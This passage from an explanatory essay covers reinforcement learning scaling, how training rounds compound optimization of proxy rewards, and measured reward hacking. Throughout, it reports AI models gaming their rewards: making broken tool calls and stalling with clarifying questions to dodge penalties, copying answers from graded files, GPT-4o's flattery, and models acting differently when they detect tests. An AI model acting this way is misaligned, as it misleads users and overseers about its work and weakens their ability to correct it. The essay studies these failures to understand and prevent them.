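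The research group Epoch AI thinks this may be too pessimistic. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes and that Ord had few data points from which to estimate a slope. The slope also depends on the training method. In a scaling-law study that Epoch AI cites, a newer recipe gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as GRPO did. If Ord's slope doubled, going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute instead of 10,000 times. The study used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it can't give the slope for frontier models. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the total cost, and Epoch AI expects that better methods and more varied tasks have improved the returns since.

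The returns also depend on the base model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model received three different amounts of extra pretraining on code. Each version then went through the same brief supervised fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning run. The versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after the same number of steps. These are only three data points, but they suggest that the same amount of reinforcement learning compute can raise proxy reward by quite different amounts.

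Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. As reinforcement learning continued, both its average score and its best score over several attempts rose on tasks outside the training set, whereas RLVR had raised only the average in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Cursor's researchers conclude that their training did more than concentrate probability on solutions the model already knew. The results may differ because Cursor never trained on the same prompt twice, while Chen and colleagues linked the loss of rare successes to repeated training on the same problems. Cursor also kept a KL term to restrain the policy.

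More compute is of little use if the model already solves its training problems. Composer came to solve most of its problems, so Cursor selected and created harder ones during the training run for Composer 2.5, which used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program and the model has to write it again, with the program's tests as the reward. Scaling up this way increases the number of proxy rewards as well as the number of attempts. Any of these proxies can be flawed, and Cursor reports that the model found increasingly sophisticated workarounds.

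### One bit per attempt

Ord explains why learning from long tasks might be slow in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model may write thousands or millions of tokens before it learns whether it succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, the result carries on average

−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) bits

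A success-or-failure result carries at most 1 bit of information on average, when the two outcomes are equally likely. The average falls to 0.47 bits if the model succeeds 90% of the time and 0.08 bits if it succeeds 99% of the time, because the result is easier to predict.

In pretraining, every token carries information. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but each token gives the model less new information as it gets better at predicting text. Ord estimates this at about 3 bits per token for most of training. As a rough check, he assumes that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters, which could store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. Dividing the bits by the tokens again gives about 3 bits per token.

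For a reasoning problem that takes 10,000 tokens, reinforcement learning therefore provides at most 0.0001 bits per token. Agents use many more tokens per task. In one set of tests, METR, which tests AI systems, let o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, counting both those it read and those it wrote. Ord guesses that the model wrote about a million of them. Training on such tasks would provide less than one bit per million tokens, while pretraining provides about 3 million bits from the same number.

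Part of the growth in reinforcement learning compute may go toward longer attempts, which add no rounds of selection. If developers lengthen attempts from 10,000 to a million tokens, the same number of attempts uses at least 100 times as much compute, but the maximum number of bits stays the same.

Ord acknowledges that his figures are upper limits and that a model may learn much less in either stage. One bit of information about whether the model solved a task may also be worth more than many bits about the wording of a website comment. Partial credit can raise the limit. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

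Cursor trained Composer 2.5 with more detailed feedback than a single final score. The model's attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a final score gives little indication of which decision was wrong. When the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, for instance, Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point in the text. The reminder changes the model's next-token probabilities, and Cursor then trains the model toward those probabilities without the reminder. This token-level feedback applies directly to the model's actions, so it is closer to imitation than to the outcome-based objectives in the catastrophe theorems, although Cursor uses it alongside an ordinary final reward.

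Ord suggests that reinforcement learning has worked so well despite this limit because it teaches narrow skills in depth. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became far better than people at individual games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. He expects reinforcement learning to bring large gains on the tasks developers train for and fewer unexpected gains elsewhere. The argument about bits doesn't establish this, since a narrow skill might also take many bits to learn. An agent with narrow training and broad knowledge from pretraining could still be very good at exploiting a flawed reward.

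### Learning a goal and amplifying a tendency

The limit of one bit per attempt restricts how much a model can learn about what its developers reward, which might seem reassuring. Suppose, as a made-up example, that pretraining and reinforcement learning each use 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Pretraining takes roughly 6 operations per parameter per token, so the model could train on about 80 trillion tokens. At 3 bits per token, that is about 250 trillion bits. Reinforcement learning takes roughly 8 operations per parameter per token, because the model also has to write the text. At a million tokens per attempt, the model could make about 60 million attempts, which provide at most 60 million bits, or about 8 megabytes. An elaborate goal with no basis in the pretrained model could be hard to teach with so little information.

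Making an existing tendency more common takes far less information. Suppose the model alters the tests in one attempt out of 1,000, and only those attempts pass. Singling out something with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, so its result carries about 0.0114 bits, and 1,000 results carry about 11.4 bits. About 1,000 attempts, with roughly one success among them, therefore provide enough information, and the run in the example has 60 million. A tendency that starts at one in a million takes only about 20 bits, though the model would need about a million attempts to produce it once.

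The number of bits in a result also doesn't limit how much that result can change the model. When a single bit marks an attempt as successful, the algorithm can make all million tokens in that attempt more likely. The model learns what to repeat from the text it wrote during the attempt.

The same reasoning applies to goals. A model trained on human writing has learned about many goals that people and fictional characters pursue. Picking one of a million goals takes only 20 bits, if the rewards distinguish it from the others. If solving the task honestly and making the tests pass earn the same reward in every training task, even a billion attempts provide no information about which one the developers want. If some tasks have faulty tests that reward only a shortcut, training favors making the tests pass.

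The exponential formula from Goldilocks' Law shows how quickly a tendency spreads. If a share p of responses have the tendency, then as optimization pressure λ rises, p grows at the rate

p · (1 − p) · (average reward with the tendency − average reward without it)

With a reward difference of 0.5, the rate is about 0.005 per unit of λ when p is 1%, and 0.125 when p is 50%. Growth is slow while the tendency is rare, then speeds up. In this formula, a tendency that doesn't affect the reward doesn't spread, and one that lowers the reward becomes rarer.

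Researchers have begun to measure such pressures in real training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for calculating which pressures make a model's traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines. Developers could learn much more about whether a harmful tendency is spreading from measurements like these than from the number of bits per attempt.

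Bits per attempt measure how much the policy can learn from its rewards, while the bits in Marklund and colleagues' theorem measure how much information the reward contains about human preferences. A short test program may contain very little information about those preferences and still grade billions of attempts.

### Equal loss, different ability

In late 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic published data showing how much their models had gained after pretraining. The exchange began on November 22, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss figures are averages per token, also called log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92.

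OpenAI measures this loss on code from its own projects that it keeps out of the training data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between about 0.70 and 0.68. A loss of 0.76 nats is about 1.1 bits per token, well below Ord's 3 bits, presumably because code is easier to predict than most text. Even at 1.1 bits, pretraining would still provide about a million times as much information per token as reinforcement learning on million-token attempts.

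A lower loss means the base model imitates text more closely. The average loss equals the KL divergence from the process that produced the text to the model, plus a constant that depends only on the text. It does not reflect later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, made this point on December 4 in his reply for Anthropic. His figures, which Faisal reports, compare loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

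| Base model's loss | Model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.902–0.904 (OpenAI's data) | GPT-4o | 127 |
| 0.902–0.904 (OpenAI's data) | o1 | 142.5 |
| 0.902–0.904 (OpenAI's data) | o3 | 149 |
| about 0.876 (OpenAI's data) | GPT-4.5 | 137 |
| nearly equal (Anthropic's data) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 |
| nearly equal (Anthropic's data) | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 133 |
| nearly equal (Anthropic's data) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 140 |

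o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, even though their base models predict text almost equally well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a rough minimum for what a model can do, but no maximum. Because each company measures loss on its own code, we can compare the shapes of their loss curves but not the values.

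The same data also show that reinforcement learning is no longer the only source of rapid progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that, apart from GPT-4.5, loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so OpenAI's gains from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining then began to improve quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data and finds that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward.

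Some of this pattern may come from how it was measured. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz warns that the graph may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could hide real improvement in the flat period. OpenAI also tested on a small amount of code, and Ord suspects that the recent drop partly reflects training on more code. Mowshowitz, however, doubts that the shape of the curve is an artifact.

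### What a cap on loss would leave open

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures but warns that a limit on pretraining loss alone would lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). In the terms of the catastrophe arguments, such a cap would restrict imitation but not the optimization of proxy rewards.

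Kaplan's evidence comes from Anthropic's own training. The company has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each with its own tasks and rewards, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents of misaligned behavior, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网, 2026). This fits the account of amplified tendencies, since a flawed environment can reward a shortcut thousands of times.

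It is weaker evidence for the comparison Kaplan draws. Flawed environments can do harm even if reinforcement learning is no more dangerous than pretraining for the same gain in ability. A better base model may also exploit a flawed environment more effectively. The Qwen results suggest this, since better pretraining led to higher rewards. A direct test would compare equally capable models, some with stronger pretraining and others with more reinforcement learning, and count how often each behaved badly.

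Pachocki himself lists advances outside pretraining among the problems with his proposal. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project find it plausible that current pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that does AI research better than any human, and that this AI could then build more capable systems without breaking the limit. They still favor the proposal as one part of a broader agreement, because it would slow progress and could be extended later.

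How much it would slow progress depends on how fast models improve at a fixed loss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026) estimates this from 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released from January 2025 to July 2026. He measured how well their base models predicted text that appeared after training, correcting for tokenizer differences. He then fitted a linear formula that predicts each finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its base model's loss.

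At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. That is 52% of the overall rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. If the same held at the frontier, a cap on loss would roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov got similar results whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text, which is some evidence against Ord's concern about code.

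Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models, especially if companies under a cap on loss put all their effort into post-training. His sample contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the jump from ordinary chatbots to reasoning models. If Anthropic's version of the index uses a similar scale, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal more than three years of progress at 6.9 points a year. Another jump like that would make the cap much less effective than his estimate implies.

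Neither Kaplan's comparisons nor Ivanov's trend measures how strongly training optimized a proxy reward. The release date in Ivanov's formula stands for everything that improved apart from the base model's loss, including supervised fine-tuning on better data. Epoch AI describes how developers train smaller models to imitate the reasoning of stronger ones, which can raise the smaller models' scores without any reward.

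Longer reasoning also accounts for part of the gain. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning enables models to do new tasks largely by teaching them to use longer outputs productively. In OpenAI's chart for o1, the rise from 20% to 80% came entirely from letting the model think longer. The model received no further training, so its training reward put no additional pressure on the policy. Pressure can also increase without any gain in ability, as it did late in Yang and colleagues' science run.

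## Repeated training rounds and successive model generations

A published KL divergence usually measures the change from one round of training, but developers rarely stop after one. They collect new preferences and run reinforcement learning again, replace the reference policy partway through a run, and use one model's outputs to train the next. Even if each round can move the model only a limited distance, the total change can keep growing over many rounds.

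### How rounds add up

Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by e^(r/β) and rescales them. Suppose developers make that policy the new reference and train on the same reward again. The next round multiplies by e^(r/β) a second time, so after k rounds

π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(k · r(y)/β)

According to a formula in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), k training rounds that each reach their best policy produce the same result as one round with β divided by k. For example, ten rounds with β = 0.1 produce the same policy as one round with β = 0.01.

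If rewards follow a bell curve, each round raises the average reward by the same amount, and the KL divergence from the original policy grows with the square of the total gain. A round of 1 nat raises the average by 1.41 standard deviations. Five such rounds raise it by 7.07 standard deviations and leave the policy 25 nats from the original. The divergences of the individual rounds add up to only 5 nats, because each is measured from the policy at the start of that round.

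The difference can be even larger for a rare behavior. Suppose one response in a million shows the behavior and scores 2.3β points higher than the rest, which all score the same. Each round then multiplies the odds of the behavior by 10.

| Round | Share of responses with the behavior | KL divergence in that round (nats) | KL divergence from the original policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.006 |
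| 4 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 9% | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 50% | 0.55 | 6.2 |
| 7 | 91% | 0.39 | 12.3 |

A developer who halted any round that exceeded 1 nat would never have intervened. In the worst case, such a limit allows even faster change. An outcome with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ can reach 0.1% in one round within the limit, then 22% and 88% in the next two. Training would be very unlikely to find that outcome, but the limit does not prevent such an increase.

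Repeated rounds of training with pass-or-fail rewards move a model much less from its starting point, because more rounds with the same checker change nothing once every response passes. After that, the model can move further only if developers add new tasks or change the checker.

### Resetting the reference on purpose

Some developers reset the reference because the KL penalty has begun to hold the model back. According to *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the KL term can dominate the loss in a long run, which shrinks the updates. The paper's method periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarts the optimizer. DeepSeek did something similar with R1-Zero, a model it trained by reinforcement learning without any supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a KL coefficient β of 0.001 and says the latest policy became the reference every 400 steps. The run lasted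 10,400 steps, or 26 such periods. If each period had reached its best policy on the same reward, the combined effect would have equaled training once with a β of about 0.00004.

Resets can make optimization more thorough. Huang and colleagues show that ordinary policy-gradient training can make the best response much rarer even while the average reward rises. In an example they constructed, the base model gives the best response at least one time in six, but training then makes that response so unlikely that recovery takes exponentially many steps. A penalty for moving away from the base model doesn't prevent this, because it has to be weak for the policy to improve much. With resets, each round can use a strong penalty to keep training stable, and the policy still approaches the highest possible reward.

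If every round reaches its best policy, the average reward after k rounds is within β · ln C / k of the maximum, where 1/C is the base model's chance of giving the best response to a prompt. With β = 1 and a chance of 1 in 1,000, the average reward comes within 0.01 points of the maximum after at most about 690 rounds. Huang and colleagues prove that simplified versions of common algorithms come close to this ideal. A strong penalty in every round therefore does not keep the policy away from the maximum of the proxy reward, where the danger lies according to the catastrophe arguments.

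In practice, training stops before the maximum, so the result also depends on the route it takes. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that resets in summarization experiments led to flatter regions, where small changes to the parameters change the reward less. The reward model was also more accurate in those regions. Resets might therefore do less harm than the equivalent cut in β, although the paper does not show that training avoids regions that are flat but wrongly scored.

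Repeated rounds also let training find rarer behavior. Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) show in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* that extra passes over a fixed set of the reference policy's responses can't add correct responses missing from that set, whereas sampling again from the improved policy makes them easier to find.

### New preferences and fresh starts

The accumulation formula assumes that the reward stays the same, but in iterated RLHF, developers collect new preferences on the latest policy's responses and retrain the reward model before each round. Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models in five successive versions in 2023 and Llama 3 in six rounds in 2024. For Llama 3, it also averaged the weights of models from different experiments.

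Using a new reward model each round helps if the models' errors differ. If each round's reward is the true reward plus a new, independent error, and each round continues from the last policy, the exponent after k rounds contains k copies of the true reward. The errors partly cancel, so their sum typically grows only with √k. After 25 rounds, the true reward term is 25 times as large as after one round, and the error term is about 5 times as large. An error that all the reward models share also grows 25-fold.

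*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested which choices matter in practice by running four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the preferences, and the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model kept positive scores even at high KL divergences. Retraining the reward model on the preferences from all rounds worked best, and most methods gained little after the third round. A small amount of overoptimization remained with every method.

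The choice of starting policy mattered just as much. Restarting every round from the supervised model, as Anthropic did in 2022, worked most reliably. This removes the accumulated KL divergence, while the reward model retains its training from earlier rounds. Policies that continued from the previous round started each new round farther from the supervised model. They overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, with average gold scores at or below zero in the third and fourth.

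Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final weights. Performance improved steadily, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover. When the reward models were small, averaging them did no better than using the newest one, but it helped more when they were larger.

Methods without a separate reward model can carry errors forward in the same way. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) notes that in iterative DPO, each round's policy usually becomes the next round's reference. If noisy preferences distort one round's policy, the next round measures its changes from that distorted policy.

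### Errors that survive retraining

New preference data corrects a reward model only if it reveals the model's mistakes, and the policy determines which responses people compare. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show that this feedback loop can reinforce the errors a policy exploits. In one small simulation, the policy at first moved toward the true optimum and then drifted away, even though the reward model kept training on new data with correct scores. Such drift was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward.

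Their remedy changes how the policy chooses responses by subtracting an estimate of how much the reward model currently overrates each one. They tested it on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model over 500 iterations. Leaving out ties, a judge preferred the corrected model's answers to the standard one's 63% of the time when the correction used the true preferences, and 55% when it estimated the errors. These results show that the correction helps, but not that the standard model got worse over the 500 iterations.

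An error can also survive because every response shares it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer prompts containing "can you" with either good responses that mentioned "AI" or poor ones that did not. When two responses had similar content, the judge, GPT-4.1, chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time. But the better responses contained the word, so the reward model learned to favor it. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of responses with the word from 19% to nearly 100%.

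Repeating RLHF with new preferences reduced this effect only slowly. Rounds two and three amplified the word about as much as the first, the fourth did so more slowly, and only the fifth largely suppressed it. By then, response quality was also improving more slowly. The new data diluted the old error but didn't contradict it, because the new comparisons came from policies that almost always used the word. Both responses in a pair usually contained it, so comparing them gave no evidence about whether the word was good or bad.

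Hahm and colleagues deliberately created this link between quality and bias, and leave open whether similar links arise in ordinary training. The bias didn't spread when the two kinds of response were equally good, but it did spread when the link was even weak. Choosing the best of 16 responses then raised the share of responses with the bias from 11% to 33%.

### A new model every five hours

Cursor shortened the cycle from months to hours by training its coding model on users' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write that Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current model, turns their reactions into rewards and updates the weights. If the new checkpoint shows no serious decline on a set of tests, it replaces the old one. The cycle takes about five hours, so the training data come from the current model or one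 very close to it. Older data, they say, would make training more likely to push behavior past the point where it helps.

In a live-user comparison of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These gains are useful, but the first two measures resemble the reactions that Cursor rewards, so they are weaker evidence about qualities users don't notice right away, such as how easy the code is to maintain.

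The model also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, the model began putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed the decline and changed the reward.

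Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in training on real use than in simulated tasks, because real users object when their work isn't done. They write that each attempt to cheat "essentially becomes a bug report". This argument holds for failures that users or monitoring can detect. At the time, users typically reacted to a suggested edit within an hour, so a security hole that nobody found for a year would not have lowered the reward.

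Small changes also add up quickly when updates are frequent. Suppose rewards follow a bell curve and each update moves the model by 0.01 nats. After 100 updates, which would take about three weeks at the fastest pace, the model would be 100 nats from where it began if every update pushed in the same direction, but about 1 nat away if the updates pushed in unrelated directions. Real feedback probably falls somewhere in between, since users' tastes are fairly stable but noisy.

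Cursor started Composer 2.5 from the same open checkpoint as Composer 2, rather than from Composer 2's weights. A restart like this discards what training had added to the earlier model's weights. But if developers reuse the same tasks and rewards, flaws in them can still affect the new model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Several checks failed together when OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, and that for each one it often tested many small changes separately and then combined them. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have tipped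 the model into sycophancy.

OpenAI believes that the changes in its update, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened the primary reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The automated evaluations and the user trial had looked good, so the only reason to hold back the update was that some expert testers had doubts. OpenAI launched it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

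The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because OpenAI's trials, like the reward, use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, though they also consider side-by-side preferences and usage. If people rate flattery highly in the moment, the reward and the trial are wrong in the same direction. A good trial result is then weak evidence about whether training has exploited the error. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

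Since withdrawing the update, the company has said it will treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good.

### Selection among candidate models

Developers also optimize when they decide which model to release. If a company trains 100 candidates and releases the one with the highest benchmark score, the best-of-n formula gives a KL divergence of ln 100 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats. This figure measures selection among whole models, not responses, so it can't be added to the nats per response in a training run. Choosing one of 100 candidates this way can make any trait at most 100 times as likely as in a randomly chosen candidate.

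On average, the selected model will score about 2.5 standard deviations above the candidates' mean, but part of that lead will come from noise and quirks of the benchmark, as in regressional Goodhart.

Testing changes one at a time allows much stronger selection. Suppose developers test 20 changes and keep the half that raise a score. With only 20 tests, they have selected one combination out of about a million, which is up to 14 nats of selection. This works as intended only if changes that help separately also help together, and OpenAI's changes did not.

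Even so, this is little selection compared with reinforcement learning, where a large run may score tens of millions of attempts. It matters because it acts on traits that no single training reward covers and recurs with every generation. If each generation starts from the last one's chosen model, choosing one of 100 candidates in each of five generations amounts to 18 nats of selection and can make a particular sequence of traits up to 10 billion times as likely.

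Users add another round of selection when they switch to the model they prefer. If everyone picked the best of ten products, that would add about 1.4 nats of selection. Users can judge qualities that a benchmark leaves out, such as whether a model's code still works a month later. But they may also reward flattery, as the people in OpenAI's trial did.

### What one model passes to the next

Restarting from a base model removes earlier changes to the weights, but the new training data can bring the same behavior back. OpenAI fine-tunes its models on responses written by people "or existing models". DeepSeek trained several smaller models on reasoning generated by R1.

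Older models' judgments can also influence newer models. To build R1's reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had its earlier model V3 compare pairs of responses. It ran each comparison four times with the responses in random order, averaged the scores and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. Random ordering reduces V3's bias toward whichever response comes first, but not any bias that appears in either order, such as a preference for confident answers. Reinforcement learning can then amplify that bias in the new model.

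Inheritance also makes KL divergences harder to interpret. Suppose a model has moved 25 nats from its base model, and developers fine-tune a new base model until it reproduces that model's responses. If they use the fine-tuned model as the reference for the next reinforcement learning run, that run starts at zero nats, even though its starting model gives the same responses as the earlier one.

Developers usually filter the outputs they reuse, which gives them a chance to remove faults, but a filter can only act on what it measures. Hahm and colleagues repeated their best-of-n test with four independent reward models, all of which scored responses without "AI" higher when the content was otherwise similar. Selection still made the word more common, because the better responses contained it. Filtering for quality can therefore spread any trait that happens to accompany quality in the earlier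 model's outputs.

### Visible and hidden failures

All of these loops select against failures that somebody notices and counts as bad. Their effect on hidden failures depends on how those failures affect the scores. Suppose that of 100 candidate models, 60 are sound, 30 have an obvious fault and 10 have a fault that no test detects. Rejecting the 30 with the obvious fault raises the share with the hidden fault from 10% to 14%, because fewer candidates remain. If the hidden fault has no effect on scores and each generation resembles the last, the share stays at 14%.

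If the fault raises scores, however, the share of models with it grows. If it doubled a model's odds of selection in each generation, 84% of models would have it after five generations. A fault that lowers scores becomes rarer even if nobody knows it exists. For example, a model that secretly skips part of its work may fail more tests as tasks get harder.

A fix can also turn a visible fault into a hidden one. If developers penalize a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, both honest work and undetected cheating become more common relative to detected cheating. Which of the two increases more depends on how common each was before and how well it scores. Wang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other can end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

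Failures are harder to see if a model behaves differently when tested. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and may then try tricks to earn more reward. Training on real use, as Cursor does, removes that difference. The opposite pattern, in which a model behaves well in tests and badly in use, would be more dangerous because tests before release would favor such a model.

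The known cases are mostly failures that people noticed quickly. Cursor found the broken tool calls and the drop in edits, and GPT-4o's sycophancy was obvious within days of its release. These cases can't show how many hidden faults survived, because they include only the faults that someone found. But they suggest that wider use often exposes hidden faults, which developers can then select against.

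Each new test that can block a release also helps select which models are released. OpenAI has been adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, and these will remove candidates that flatter people in the ways the evaluations cover. Over many releases, the surviving models may pass partly because they flatter people in ways the evaluations miss. A separate test that developers never use for training or for choosing a model could reveal this, if scores on it fell behind scores on the other tests.

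## What stronger reinforcement learning has produced in practice

Cursor's broken tool calls and GPT-4o's flattery exploited gaps in a reward without tampering with the system that calculated it. Coding agents can go further because they can read files, run programs and sometimes access the tests that grade them. Their cheating would support the catastrophe arguments most strongly if it increased as the same model received more reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and if it took extreme forms, as edge instantiation predicts. It would support them less if models were only repeating common shortcuts they had learned in pretraining.

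### How often finished models cheat

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the reward hacking rates that METR published in June 2025 for five versions of a prompt. The rate was 80% with the original wording, 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended, 80% with "Please do not cheat" and 70% with "Please do not reward hack". It was also 70% when the prompt explained that the code would help Alzheimer's research. All five figures are multiples of 5%, so METR may have made only about 20 attempts per prompt. That would be too few to rank the prompts, but none of the changes brought the rate below 70%.

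Some 2026 models have done no better. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a passage that Rogero quotes, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack the task in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. In June, Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. METR also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested on the same setup, and METR did not consider the model's scores a robust measure of its abilities.

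How often models cheat depends heavily on the task. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models jobs such as cleaning data, analyzing logs and speeding up code. Each job had an honest solution, but also shortcuts like those in common test setups, such as grading files the agent could read. Harder versions kept the same shortcuts but made the honest solution longer, typically 23 tool calls instead of 12. The table shows how often some of the models cheated.

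| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

DeepSeek built V3 and R1-Zero on the same pretrained model, then trained V3 mainly with supervised fine-tuning and R1-Zero only with reinforcement learning. Thaman calls the gap between them strong evidence, though not a clean test, that training dominated by reinforcement learning is associated with more hacking. R1-Zero also lacked the supervised examples that showed V3 how to behave, which could explain part of the gap.

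The other comparisons are harder to interpret. o3 cheated more than o1 and, by Ord's estimate, received about ten times as much reinforcement learning, but the two models also differ in other ways. Opus 4.5 cheated less than the older 3.7 Sonnet, although it probably received more reinforcement learning if Anthropic followed the industry trend. Thaman groups the newer Claude models with those for which reinforcement learning is one part of a broader safety and helpfulness process. That process may matter more than the amount of reinforcement learning.

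Comparisons between more and less capable models are just as mixed. According to Rogero, Cursor found that more capable models generally hack more, except for GPT models, and the benchmark ImpossibleBench showed the same pattern, except for Claude models. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models hacked less.

Most of the hacks in Thaman's tests look like ordinary shortcuts. The most common kinds were skipping or making up intermediate steps (31%) and taking answers from files near the task (24%). In one log analysis task, the honest solution takes about eight tool calls, but o3 found a file that already contained the answers and copied them in two calls. Human programmers know such tricks, and a model trained on web text has probably read about them. Where the models' reasoning was visible, 72% of the cheating runs included an explicit rationale, often that the shortcut was more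 efficient.

### More training on the same tasks

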